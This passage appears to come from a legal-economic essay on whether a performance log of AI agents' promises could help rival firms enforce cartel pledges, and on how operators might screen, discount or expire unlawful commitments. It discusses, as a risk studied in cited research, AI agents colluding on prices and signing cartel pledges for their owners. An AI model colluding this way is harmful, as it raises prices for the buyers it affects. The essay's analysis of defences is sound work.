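If buyers won't prepay an agent without a record, whoever decides which promises may enter the log has a lot of control over who can trade. Suppose a new mill promises bakeries that it will beat any rival's price by 2%. The established mills, which have seats on the operator's rules committee, call the promise anticompetitive. Their objection would sound plausible, since promises about rivals' prices sometimes do discourage price cuts. The committee refuses to log the new mill's promises, so the mill can't build the record it needs to sell to strangers.

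Something similar happened in the American market for electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. A private association was due to vote on approving plastic conduit in its safety code. Allied Tube, which made steel conduit, recruited 155 people to attend and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and travel. According to Richman, none of them spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the company from antitrust liability, but only in 1988, long after the vote.

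When the Autorité de la concurrence consulted the industry in early 2026, most respondents worried about the governance of technical standards for AI agents. They feared that a dominant firm, or a small group including one, might capture a protocol and impose its own conditions. Some online retailers said that whoever controls the standard will control the sector, because it could set unreasonable terms for merchants and payment providers. The respondents were discussing protocols that connect agents to websites and to each other, but an operator whose log every buyer consults before paying would have similar power over sellers.

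American courts already limit this kind of power. When the New York Stock Exchange had the telephone connections to some outside dealers cut off, the Supreme Court would not accept the exclusion without evidence that the exchange's procedures and criteria served competition. A screening operator with enough market power might also have to give reasons and hear appeals, which costs money. If rival mills ran the log together, they would start to resemble the fashion guild, which the Court criticised for setting up private tribunals to judge and punish rule-breakers.

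A court is very unlikely to object if an operator refuses to record a bare promise between two rivals to charge $10. The danger lies in judging promises whose legality depends on the market, such as a mill's promise to supply only one bakery in town. An operator that sees one promise and knows nothing about the town will refuse some legal promises and record some illegal ones. So the fear of a powerful operator is a strong argument against letting it judge every promise, but a much weaker one against letting it refuse the few kinds that are always illegal.

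An open registry may have nobody who can refuse to record a promise. Schrepel writes that public blockchains have no proper governance beyond their consensus mechanism, the procedure the network uses to agree on what to add. Their creators don't control who uses them. He qualifies this in a footnote with "at least not yet", since several teams were building systems in which users could vote on changes, and adds that decentralised systems often need governance once they become large. The Filecoin copy of ERC-8004, which has an owner, suggests that he was right.

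Leaving legality to the courts also requires a way to reflect their decisions in the log. Imagine that the northern mill breaks its pledge to stay out of the south, and a court declares the pledge void three years later. All that time, the mill has carried a breach mark for competing, which competition law is meant to protect. If nobody can alter past entries, the mill can at best attach a note, as anyone can under ERC-8004, and hope that the buyers' agents read it. Even people who want to record every promise therefore need a rule for what happens to breach marks after a judgment.

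### What a signed pledge would prove

Cartels have traditionally avoided leaving documents. If two mills log a pledge and one later gives investigators the text, a match with the logged hash would show that both mills' keys had signed those exact words by the date of the entry. The other mill would find that very hard to explain away.

Competition authorities already reward this kind of evidence through leniency programmes, under which the first cartel member to confess and cooperate can escape punishment. The European Commission can spare the first qualifying applicant the whole fine and reduce the fines of later applicants who add significant evidence. Its leniency notice gives more weight to documents written at the time than to later recollections. The US Department of Justice offers the first qualifying company protection from criminal prosecution. A cartel member with the text of a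 logged pledge would have a strong application ready.

If this risk is high enough, mills won't enter the pledge. Using the same invented numbers as before, suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the pledge is worth 5 a period to each mill. Starting today, it is worth 5/(1 − 0.8), or 25. If the fine would be 100 in today's money, a mill gains from the pledge only if it thinks the chance of paying that fine is below one in four. Defenders of the log would hope that a signed document raises that chance above one in four.

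Schrepel's opacity effect, the difficulty outsiders have in seeing what a cartel is doing, gives reason for doubt. Users appear on a public blockchain as strings of characters derived from private keys, which they store outside the network. He argues that investigators can't seize the keys there, and that even a key somebody hands over doesn't reveal its owner's real name. Colluders can also move the details "off-chain", into a separate system that only they can open, or onto a "sidechain", a blockchain that runs alongside the main one. He expects sidechains to make competition agencies' work harder.

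An investigator without the text would learn very little from an entry in a content-blind log, only that two keys recorded a promise on a certain day and that an attester later reported it kept. If the mills were careless, the investigator might be able to guess the text, because a hash of "I will charge $10 a sack" is easy to match by hashing thousands of likely sentences until one fits. Competent designers prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. The mills would then have to reveal both the text and the number for the investigator to check the entry. They could also destroy both, leaving an entry that nobody can ever read.

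If the log shows who the parties are, however, the existence of a promise between two mills might be useful evidence, because mills rarely sell flour to each other. A competition authority could look for promises between competing firms, check whether their prices moved together afterwards, and demand the text of the promises. American courts require more than parallel prices before they infer a conspiracy, and Richman lists information sharing among rivals as one of the extra facts they have accepted. A recorded promise between the two mills should be at least as suggestive. Investigators can't see such patterns in a cartel that meets in a hotel bar. But a careful cartel would route its promises through separate keys or a friendly intermediary, so this method would mostly catch careless ones.

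An automatic check that reports a breach whenever a posted price falls below $10 would serve the cartel well as an attester, but anybody can inspect its code if it runs on a public blockchain. The mills could instead keep the check on a private server, and then everyone who relies on the mark would have to trust whoever runs that server.

A leniency programme can also let a cartel punish cheats with the proof that was supposed to undermine the pledge. If the northern mill breaks the pledge, the southern mill can give the signed text to the authorities, escape its own fine and leave its rival to pay 100. The northern mill would then lose far more than the 30 it gained by cheating, even if no bakery looked at the log.

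The northern mill can respond by cheating and confessing on the same morning. It then gains 30 and avoids the fine but still loses 20 to the southern mill's retaliation, so it comes out 10 ahead before counting the breach mark. A mark that costs 4 a period for ever amounts to a loss of 16, which turns the gain of 10 into a loss of 6. But if the bakeries soon learned why the mill had the mark, they would stop avoiding the mill. The mark would cost about 9.4 if the reason became public after four periods and about 10.8 if it took five, so confessing is profitable only if the bakeries learn the reason within four periods.

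Leniency applicants usually can't disclose their application straight away, because the Commission's notice requires them to keep it confidential in the early stages so that other members don't destroy evidence. Cartel investigations often last for years. Bakeries that overpaid can also claim damages from a member that confessed. So the log gives a member that wants to come forward better evidence, but the unexplained breach mark also gives it a reason to stay quiet. Authorities could remove that reason if they could cancel the mark on the day a member confessed, but the log would then no longer treat all promises alike.

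### When the record-keeper breaks the law

The people who run the log may not be free to leave legality to the courts, because the courts may fine them too. The most relevant cases concern AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that managed trade associations. In its first case, producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics, had divided their market by quota. AC-Treuhand kept the original agreements in its safe, organised meetings and calculated how far each producer had strayed from its quota. Apart from their secrecy, these records were close to a performance log for a cartel. The European Commission fined the consultancy €1,000 in 2003, a token amount for a kind of case that was then new, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2008.

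The Commission fined AC-Treuhand again in 2009, this time €174,000 for each of two cartels in heat stabilisers, additives that protect plastics. The firm had organised and attended meetings, collected and supplied sales data, and offered to mediate disputes between the producers. It argued that Article 101 didn't apply, because it neither made nor sold stabilisers and so had no competition to restrict. Advocate General Wahl, who gave the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion, largely agreed.

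In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (C-194/14 P, 2015), the Court of Justice held that Article 101 covers anyone who takes part in an anticompetitive agreement, whether or not they trade in the affected market. The Commission must prove that the firm meant to contribute to the cartel's common objectives by its own conduct. It must also prove that the firm either knew what the others planned or were doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk. AC-Treuhand had provided its services fully aware of their purpose.

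A few months later, in *Eturas* (C-74/14, 2016), the Court considered what the users of a shared system can be presumed to know. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through the same booking software. Its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still offer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined the software company and thirty agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

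The Court of Justice held that sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency knew about it. A national court could infer knowledge from the message and other consistent evidence, as long as the agency had a fair chance to rebut the inference. An agency that did know could be presumed to have joined in, unless it publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

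Under the law, a firm can show that it stayed out of a cartel by publicly distancing itself from it or by giving larger discounts, but if the firm's agent has already entered the pledge, the log will record either act as a breach. It is also unclear how *Eturas* would apply to a firm whose agent read a message that no employee saw. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, which leaves the firm little room to blame the software.

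In the United States, an organiser can also be liable without competing in the market. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple, which wanted to sell e-books, had organised an agreement among publishers to raise their prices. But a conspirator has to share what the Supreme Court calls "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and knowing about someone else's crime usually isn't enough. In *Falcone* (1940), the Court acquitted suppliers of sugar and yeast who may have known that some of their customers ran illegal stills. In *Direct Sales* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that had for years sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could need and encouraged him to buy in bulk. Both are general conspiracy cases, so courts might apply them somewhat differently to a log.

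Richman discusses two antitrust cases about record-keeping itself. In *Eastern States* (1914), lumber retailers circulated a list of wholesalers that also sold directly to consumers. The Court held this illegal because the list's only purpose was to get retailers to stop buying from those wholesalers. In *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), the Court allowed cement producers to investigate whether buyers were honouring their contracts and to share what they found, since this helped prevent fraud. An ordinary log of deliveries looks like the cement producers' reports, but a log that rival mills set up to track one another's prices looks more like the lumber list, even if every mark in it is accurate.

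### New rules for shared pricing tools and AI agents

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody to adopt the price or term it recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust statute, because a complaint no longer has to contain facts tending to rule out independent action.

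Nobody seems to have tested whether these words cover a performance log. A log contains no prices or recommendations, but "any method" is broad, and a shared record of who had kept to $10 arguably uses competitors' data and stabilises a price. The operator would still be liable only if it were part of a conspiracy or coerced somebody, so a general log of deliveries should be safe.

New York's 2025 law on rent-setting software covers only housing but goes further in one respect. It applies to anyone who knowingly "or with reckless disregard" facilitates an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by running software that coordinates them. An operator in that market could not defend itself simply by saying it had never checked.

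The opinion from France's Autorité de la concurrence is the most detailed official document so far on competition among AI agents, and it is cautious about collusion. The authority did not set out to decide whether any conduct breaks Articles 101 or 102, and it says in its press release, *AI agents*, that it does not prejudge any future enforcement. Several firms had told the authority that agents might collude, but it writes that this risk is not certain to arise at the current stage of development. Respondents thought collusion would require agents to take on a larger role, setting prices for online shops and negotiating them for buyers.

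The authority recommends fully enforcing existing rules before making new ones. If new measures are needed, it would start with guidance and other non-binding instruments, and it wants any legislation passed at EU level. It also asks for open and transparent standards for commerce by agents, so that no dominant firm controls them. That recommendation supports the concern about a powerful gatekeeper, but it doesn't settle whether a log should accept cartel pledges.

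Emanuele Tarantino, the European Commission's chief competition economist, has said that the risk of agents colluding on their own initiative requires "serious reflections" from enforcers, according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*. That is a different problem from two agents signing a pledge, which existing law already covers. Agents that raise prices without agreeing on anything may not be breaking the law.

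### How much the operator knows

Suppose a flour millers' association runs the log. Its staff read the northern and southern mills' pledge, appoint the attester and call both sides when a truck crosses the river. The association would almost certainly be liable under *AC-Treuhand*, and an American court would probably treat it as a member of the conspiracy. It could hardly defend itself by saying that it records all promises alike.

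The law is much less clear for a software company that stores promises in readable form, charges a small fee for each and never looks at them. It could have found the pledge with a simple search. In the EU that might satisfy the part of the *AC-Treuhand* test about foreseeing the cartel and accepting the risk, but the Commission would also have to prove that the company meant to contribute to the cartel's aims, which would be difficult if nearly all its entries concern deliveries. In the United States the company looks more like the sugar seller than the morphine seller. Its position gets worse if a bakery complains and the company deliberately avoids looking, because American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Wilful blindness means believing that something is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

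An operator that receives only hashes can't read the pledge, so it has the best defence, especially if it chose this design to keep its customers' order books private. The design would not help an operator that advertised the log to firms wanting to hide their agreements from the authorities. It also doesn't protect the attester, who has to know enough about the promise to say whether somebody broke it. A third party that reads the pledge and reports the breach does much the same work as AC-Treuhand did when it calculated deviations from the quotas. That comparison doesn't apply to a haulier who reports only that a truck crossed the river, without knowing why anyone asked.

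These rules give an operator that wants to accept every promise a good reason not to read any of them. Not reading them makes the operator safer from prosecution, but it also means the bakeries keep punishing price cutters without knowing it. If the operator published every promise in full, bakeries and prosecutors could read the pledges themselves. But the operator could then see the pledges too, and lawful businesses would lose their privacy.

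An operator that stores only hashes can still learn what a pledge says. The northern mill's lawyer may send it the text, with the random number needed to match the entry, and ask it to remove the breach mark. The operator then knows that the mark punishes a firm for leaving a cartel. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that host other people's content are generally not liable for illegal material they don't know about, but must act quickly once they do. It is unclear whether a performance log counts as such a host and whether that protection extends to competition fines. If the operator can remove the mark but chooses to leave it until a court rules, it will have a harder time claiming that it had no part in enforcing the pledge.

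## The case for screening commitments, or for not counting unlawful ones

Screening at entry keeps a cartel pledge out of the log, while a not-counting rule leaves it there without effect. Either way, the northern mill ends up without a damaging breach mark. But screening requires somebody to judge every promise before anything has gone wrong, whereas a not-counting rule requires a judgment only about disputed promises. By the time a disputed promise is judged, though, the mill may already have lost some business because of the mark.

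Nobody seems to have proposed either rule for a log of AI agents' promises, but contract law and designs for governing agents include rules similar to both.

### Refusing a promise and ignoring one

Researchers who write rules for groups of software agents distinguish regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, from enforcement, which watches for the act and punishes it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, then tests its own enforcement scheme. Screening commitments before they enter the log is a form of regimentation. The mills can still make their pledge, but they can't record it, so nothing has to be undone later. That is an advantage if nobody can delete entries.

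A not-counting rule instead withdraws a punishment, much as courts refuse to enforce an unlawful bargain. In *Continental Wall Paper v. Voight* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court cannot help a party collect the gains from an illegal contract. Marking the northern mill down in the log for selling flour in the south would give the southern mill that kind of help. This is only an analogy, because a bakery that avoids a mill is not acting as a court.

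Automation strengthens the analogy, though. Schrepel cites the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's point that smart contracts escape judicial oversight, including the defence that a contract was illegal. He also quotes the economist Hitoshi Matsushima, who warns that a blockchain lets people carry out agreements whether or not they are legal. A rule against counting unlawful commitments would build the defence of illegality into the log.

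*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, addresses bad-faith bargaining and collusion but doesn't connect them. For bad-faith bargaining, it recommends reputation mechanisms and binding commitment devices such as smart contracts. For collusion, it recommends monitoring, and it describes a marketplace that bans price collusion and suspends agents whose prices rise together. Its entry on commitment devices makes no exception for promises to collude.

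*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes testing how agents behave before they may make market decisions. This would screen agents instead of promises. The tests target tacit collusion, where there is no promise to exclude from a log. A certified agent might still sign a pledge if its owner told it to.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a scheme in which one program turns public market results into cases backed by evidence. Another program applies only the sanctions listed in a public document, which also explains how to regain good standing. In simulated markets with two firms, the scheme cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A written ban in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement, so a ban in an operator's terms of use may not work either.

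### How a log could refuse a cartel pledge

The simplest screen is a list of accepted commitment types. The operator publishes a form for each type, such as delivering goods by a certain time, paying a sum or keeping a service running. Agents fill in the blanks, and the log's software checks the form before accepting the entry. There is no form for "I will charge $10 a sack", so the mills can't enter that promise, and nobody has to decide whether it is legal.

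The software needs to read the promise to check it, but it could then store only the hash. Alternatively, the agents could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Reid and colleagues recommend something similar so that an agent can prove it has enough money without disclosing its balance.

They also observe that agents have fewer ways to collude openly if they can't exchange free-form text, but warn that two parties can attach different meanings to the same field of a standard message. Mills could do this on purpose. How easily a pledge can pass for a delivery is a separate question.

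A list of approved forms delays unusual lawful promises. A new mill that wants to promise bakeries 2% off any rival's price has to wait until somebody writes a form for that promise, and whoever writes the forms has the power over newcomers that critics of screening fear.

An operator could avoid much of this by accepting every promise except those that fail a two-part test:

1. Do the parties sell the same product?
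2. Does the promise concern what either charges other customers, how much it produces, which customers or territories it serves, or what it bids?

The log rejects a promise only if both answers are yes, so the operator never has to guess how a court would judge it. It rejects the two mills' territorial pledge. It accepts a promise by the northern mill to sell the southern one 100 sacks at $9, because $9 is the price of that sale and both mills can still charge bakeries what they like. It also accepts a mill's promise to supply only one bakery in town, since the mill and the bakery don't compete.

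The American per se rule, which covers much the same promises, supports keeping the list of refusals this short. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a court's remark that the rule saves judges from examining the actual effects of each agreement. An operator is much less able than a judge to examine effects, so it has even more reason to refuse only the kinds of promises it can identify without doing so.

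The test would still refuse some lawful promises, such as an agreement between two small mills to bid jointly for an army contract that neither could fill alone. The mills could sign an ordinary contract and sue if it were broken, so they would lose only the use of the log. That loss matters, though, if they are in different countries and the contract is small.

Somebody also has to know what each party sells. Under ERC-8004, owners write their agents' descriptions themselves, so a mill's agent could call itself a haulier. The operator would need business registration numbers or something else that costs money to fake.

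### Showing the kind of promise without its terms

If each promise had a declared category, readers could see what sort of promise an agent broke while the terms stayed private. The mill's record might show two breaches under "delivery" and one under "dealings with competitors". A bakery could then count the late deliveries and ignore the other breach. If all bakeries and lenders did that, the northern mill would lose no lawful business by breaking its territorial pledge, and the pledge would fail without anybody ruling on its legality.

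Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a similar structure for agents that write software. Their framework keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, and a policy engine consults only the cards relevant to the job. They want to stop a good debugger from passing as a good security auditor, and lawfulness is not part of their argument. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses a related idea, in which agents hold signed credentials for specific kinds of task. A log built on ERC-8004 could put the category in a free-form tag, which readers can use as a filter.

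The mills will be tempted to label their pledge "delivery". The operator could make the attester confirm the label, since an attester has to know something about the promise anyway. A false label would also give the operator an easy reason to strike the entry later. The operator could tell from the text that a promise to stay out of the south is not a delivery, whereas proving it unlawful could take years.

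Categories also reveal some information about lawful business. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* criticizes ERC-8004 for permanently publishing the parties to each piece of feedback, the score and the task tags, which lets a competitor study who deals with whom. It proposes credentials that hide some of this. But if a log hid the parties as well as the terms, outsiders would be unlikely to notice that two mills were making promises to each other.

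A challenge period is meant to give others time to notice an unlawful pledge. For a few days after an entry appears, a bakery or a competition authority could ask a reviewer to read its text. The bakery would see only the names of the two mills and the entry's category, but that may be enough to make it suspicious. If the reviewer found a cartel pledge, the operator would cancel the entry before anyone had a breach mark.

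A promise made on Wednesday to deliver forty sacks at noon on Friday can't wait a week for approval, so entries would have to count provisionally. Challengers would also have to put down a deposit. Xiong and colleagues found that fabricating or ruining an agent's reputation under ERC-8004 cost a median of about five and a half cents on Ethereum, and less than half a cent on the two other networks they studied. If challenges were that cheap, the established mills could contest everything the new mill promised.

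Developers have built parts of such a procedure. In the *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* discussion thread, one developer describes software that sends a dispute to an automated court and writes the outcome into both the validation and the reputation registry. That court decides whether a computer did a calculation correctly, a far easier question than whether two sellers are competitors. The draft standard for paid jobs, by Crapis and colleagues, lets the evaluator reject a job after the client has funded it and before the provider has submitted any work. An evaluator could then reject a job whose only task was to hold a price.

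### Leaving the entry in place but not counting it

Suppose the territorial pledge gets into the log anyway. The northern mill sells flour in the south, the southern mill reports it, and the northern mill gets a breach mark. Somebody brings the text to a reviewer, who checks it against the hash, applies the two-part test and publishes a ruling that the entry doesn't count. When buyers' software adds up the northern mill's record, it leaves the mark out.

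The rule has to cover kept promises as well. Otherwise each mill could log "I will stay out of your territory this week" every Monday and gain 52 kept commitments a year for doing nothing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a milder form of this trick, in which an agent improves its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

If a log has an owner, the owner may be able to strike a mark by deleting it. Schrepel notes that the owner of a private blockchain can edit and delete entries, but a dishonest owner could use the same power to remove deserved marks or destroy evidence. ERC-8004 has no way to delete feedback, but a reviewer could attach its rulings as replies. Ethereum's published text gives the similar example of a data service that tags feedback as spam. Chishti and colleagues give each piece of evidence a field for later disputes and reversals.

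An attached ruling works only if buyers' software reads it. The northern mill gains 30 by breaking the pledge and loses 20 in today's money to the southern mill's retaliation. A permanent mark costs it another 16 if every buyer and lender counts the mark. If the buyers and lenders who ignore rulings account for a share r of that 16, the pledge holds when 20 + 16r ≥ 30, or when r is at least 0.625. The pledge therefore fails only if those who respect rulings account for more than 37.5% of the 16.

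Logging an unlawful pledge without counting it preserves the signed evidence that prosecutors would want, which refusing the entry might not. This advantage is limited, because mills that knew their pledge wouldn't count would have no reason to log it. The log would contain evidence only from mills that hoped their pledge wouldn't be identified as unlawful.

### When a lawful sale comes with an unlawful promise

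Businesses rarely put a cartel pledge in a separate document if they can include it in a legitimate deal. The leading American case on such combined agreements is *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about a sale of onions.

According to Kelly, an onion grower, Kosuga and another dealer claimed to control about a thousand railway cars of onions. They threatened to depress the price by delivering the onions on the futures exchange unless the growers bought a large quantity. The growers agreed to buy 287 cars. The dealers promised not to deliver any onions on the futures market for the rest of the season, and the growers promised not to deliver those they had bought. Kelly's share was 50 cars at $960 each. He collected 13, paid part of the money and then stopped. Kosuga resold the rest after the price had fallen and sued for the difference. Kelly replied that the sale was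 an inseparable part of an illegal agreement.

The Court assumed that the agreement was illegal and made Kelly pay anyway. No court could have enforced the promise to stay off the futures market. But the sale, at a fair price, was "an intelligible economic transaction in itself", and enforcing it did not enforce that promise.

The Court reached the opposite result in the wallpaper case, where a group of manufacturers had pooled their sales through one company that charged the prices fixed by the pool. The Court would not order a customer to pay, because the order would itself have carried out the price fixing. Under *Kelly*, the defence is limited to cases like this, where a court's judgment would enforce the conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. The Connecticut Supreme Court was still citing *Kelly* on this point in 2020.

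An operator could copy this by asking which act led to the breach mark. Suppose the northern mill sells the southern mill 100 sacks at $10, and each promises in the same document to stay out of the other's territory. The northern mill's breach mark should count if it delivers only 90 sacks, but not if it delivers all 100 and also sells to southern bakeries. The attester must report which promise the mill broke, or the mills must enter the two promises separately. If the log has only one hash and one outcome for the whole document, its readers can't tell which promise was broken.

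The Court's condition that the price be fair matters here too. If the southern mill agrees to pay $25 a sack for flour that any bakery can buy for $10, the extra $1,500 looks like a fee for staying out of the south. The sale then carries out the cartel agreement, as it did with the wallpaper, and the log shouldn't count a failure to pay the extra. A reviewer would have to know the going price of flour to spot this. The Court said that asking whether a contract is "divisible" may be circular, so an operator shouldn't expect a formula to settle every bundle.

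### How many marks an operator has to strike

A reviewer can miss a lot of cartel pledges and still do some good. With δ at 0.8, if the operator strikes the marks for broken cartel pledges with probability s as soon as they appear, the expected cost of a mark falls from 16 to 16(1 − s). The pledge holds only if

20 + 16(1 − s) ≥ 30, which is the same as s ≤ 0.375.

Striking more than 37.5% of these marks makes the pledge fail, even if most of them remain. If the southern mill reports only 80% of breaches, striking 22% is enough.

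This works because the northern mill has to decide whether to cheat before it knows if its mark will stand. Screening at entry with the same accuracy is less effective, because the mills learn immediately whether their pledge has been accepted. A screen that catches 40% of pledges lets the other 60% through, and if nobody reviews those later, a mark still means losing the full 16, so the pledges hold. The mills can also reword a refused pledge and try again. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance, about 94% of cartels would get a pledge accepted within three attempts. An operator that screens at entry should therefore keep the power to strike marks afterwards.

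The 37.5% depends heavily on how patient the mills are. At a δ of 0.85, retaliation alone costs 28.3 and a permanent mark 22.7, so the operator would have to strike about 93% of marks. Above 0.857, the pledge holds without any log, so striking every mark achieves nothing. Supporters of a not-counting rule can say that it removes whatever help the log gives a cartel, but not that the cartel will collapse.

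Delay also makes striking marks less effective, because the northern mill loses 4 in every period before the operator strikes its mark. If that takes one period, the operator has to strike 47% of marks, and if it takes three, 73%. If it takes five, even striking every mark is not enough. If a period is three months, the reviewer has about a year, so a court that takes three years to declare the pledge void would act too late. Someone quicker has to make at least a provisional decision.

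### Letting marks expire

Expiry requires no judgment about the promise, because every breach mark disappears after a fixed time. It therefore works equally well on a pledge that the mills have disguised perfectly. But it also weakens the deterrent against cheating a bakery.

The table compares the territorial pledge with two lawful promises. A mark has to cost the northern mill at least 10 to keep it out of the south. An agent could gain 6 by breaking one of the lawful promises and 12 by breaking the other, perhaps because the second customer has paid more in advance. For simplicity, a mark is the only penalty for cheating a customer.

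| How long a mark lasts | Cost of the mark today | Territorial pledge | Lawful promise, gain of 6 | Lawful promise, gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 5.8 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 periods | 7.8 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 4 periods | 9.4 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 5 periods | 10.8 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 7 periods | 12.6 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| For ever | 16.0 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

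Marks must last at least five periods to enforce the pledge. If they lapse after four, the smaller lawful promise is still enforceable, but a bakery can no longer rely on the log for the larger one. It would have to pay less in advance or lock the money up until the flour arrived. Less patient sellers also become less reliable, because the smaller promise needs a δ of about 0.645 with four-period marks, compared with 0.6 with permanent ones.

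Marks could fade instead of vanishing. Chishti and colleagues give recent evidence more weight than old evidence when they calculate a reputation. If a mark loses a fixed share of its effect each period, the territorial pledge fails once that share exceeds 15%, while the smaller lawful promise survives until the share reaches about 42%.

That looks like a comfortable gap, but it again depends on patience. At a δ of 0.85, a mark that lasts a single period is enough to enforce the pledge, so an operator would have to abolish marks almost entirely. Expiry could usefully supplement a not-counting rule, mainly because it limits the harm when nobody removes a mark that should not count, but it is a poor substitute for the rule. Where the log shows categories, the operator could also let marks for dealings with competitors expire quickly and keep marks for undelivered flour.

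### "That promise was illegal anyway"

If unlawful promises don't count, an agent that breaks a lawful one can falsely claim it was unlawful. For example, an agent that failed to deliver forty sacks could say the promise was part of an illegal scheme and ask the operator to remove the mark from its record.

Courts have long known about this problem. In *Kelly*, the Court quoted an older opinion that called the defence of illegality "a very dishonest one", which judges allow only for the public's sake. Kelly had signed the agreement himself and raised its illegality after the onions lost value. The Court said that a rule rewarding buyers like him for enforcing antitrust law would create "a very strange class of private attorneys general".

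The excuse weakens the log only if it succeeds often. If false pleas succeed with probability f, the expected loss from a mark for cheating a customer is 16(1 − f), so the lawful promise with a gain of 6 holds as long as f is no more than 62.5%. To break the cartel, the operator has to strike more than 37.5% of the marks for broken cartel pledges. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would therefore break the cartel and still protect that promise. But the promise with a gain of 12 fails if more than 25% of false pleas succeed, so customers who pay a lot in advance need a reviewer who can tell false pleas from true ones.

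The two-part test makes that fairly easy in most cases. A mill that failed to deliver flour to a bakery can't claim that the two were competing sellers, so the reviewer can reject its plea without reading any further. Only promises between competitors are left. For those, the agent asking the operator to strike a mark should have to produce:

- the text of the promise and the random number needed to match it to the hash
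- evidence that the other party sells the same product
- evidence that it got the mark for breaking the forbidden promise, and not for failing to deliver or pay under a lawful sale in the same document
- proof that it has returned any payment it took for goods it didn't deliver.

The last item follows from Justice Holmes's principle, adopted in *Kelly*, that people should not get other people's property for nothing while pretending to buy it. It would have ruled out Kelly's plea about the 13 cars of onions he collected.

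Punishing failed pleas would discourage false pleas, but also true ones. If a failed plea brought a second mark as damaging as the first, an agent would make a false plea only if it had a better than even chance of success. The northern mill would also risk a second mark by making a true plea, which would add 32(1 − s) to its expected loss. The reviewer would then have to accept more than about 69% of true pleas, instead of 37.5%, to make leaving the cartel worthwhile for the mill. Charging a modest fee, which the operator refunds if the plea succeeds, would probably do less harm.

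A true plea is also a confession. A liar would have to hand over a document that looks like evidence of a cartel, which should discourage most false pleas. But the northern mill really has been in a cartel. If pleading creates more than a 16% chance of a fine worth 100, the expected fine is more than the mill loses from the mark, and the mill will keep quiet. The rule would then depend on bakeries and competition authorities to challenge the entry, or on authorities having the power to cancel the mark of a mill that applies for leniency.

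The operator could appoint a reviewer who reads the text in confidence and publishes only the ruling. The northern mill would still take a risk, because an authority might later demand the reviewer's files. The southern mill should be allowed to reply, because the northern mill might have deserved the mark. But to defend the mark, the southern mill would have to argue in writing that a promise between two rivals to stay out of each other's territory was lawful, so it might choose not to defend it.

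## Whether reputation has enforced unlawful agreements among people

Screening promises costs money and keeps some lawful ones out of the log, so it is worth doing only if a log would make cartels' existing methods more effective. Logs of AI agents' promises are too new for us to know whether they would. But merchants and trade associations have kept records of each other's conduct for more than a century, and several of those records ended up in court.

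### A picture on the wall of the diamond club

The New York Diamond Dealers Club probably keeps the closest human counterpart to a performance log. When Richman studied the club, it had about 1,800 members, who handled more than 95% of the diamonds imported into the United States. Most were middlemen between the mines and the jewellers. A stone usually changes hands several times on the way, so members trade with each other constantly.

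Members of the diamond dealers' club may take their disputes only to the club's arbitrators, who are also dealers. After hearing a case, the panel announces who owes money, how much, and the date of the decision. A dealer who pays immediately stays in good standing, but one who doesn't pay loses his membership, and the club hangs his picture in its trading hall with a caption saying that he failed to comply. The world's 22 other diamond exchanges put up similar pictures.

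These announcements leave out nearly as much as a content-blind log would. A dealer in Antwerp learns a name, a date and a sum, but not what the dispute was about. The arbitrators do know, and they understand the trade well enough to judge whether the claim has merit, whereas a log's attester might check only whether a truck arrived. The club also lets a dealer who broke his word pay what he owes and keep his good name, so it posts his picture for ignoring the panel, not for the original breach.

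Members are free to trade with a dealer the club has expelled, but Richman writes that they refuse because it would damage their own reputations. Readers of a performance log would have less reason to refuse, since a bakery's own record would not suffer if it ordered from a mill with a recorded breach.

Much of the club's power to enforce agreements comes from outside its records. Most members belong to family businesses, so a dealer about to retire still has a reason to pay, because his children will inherit his reputation. Many also belong to observant Jewish communities, whose synagogues withhold honours from people with bad reputations. An AI agent has no congregation, and under ERC-8004 its owner can sell its identity. The diamond trade's success therefore probably overstates how well a record alone could enforce promises, whether lawful ones such as delivering flour or unlawful ones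 such as fixing its price.

The club can also correct mistakes. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then realised he had mislaid it. The arbitrators made him apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. Leading members sometimes help restore the reputation of a dealer who defaulted because of a miscalculation. Either remedy would be hard to copy with a content-blind log, since both need somebody who knows what happened.

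### A boycott, a price list and a 25-carat diamond

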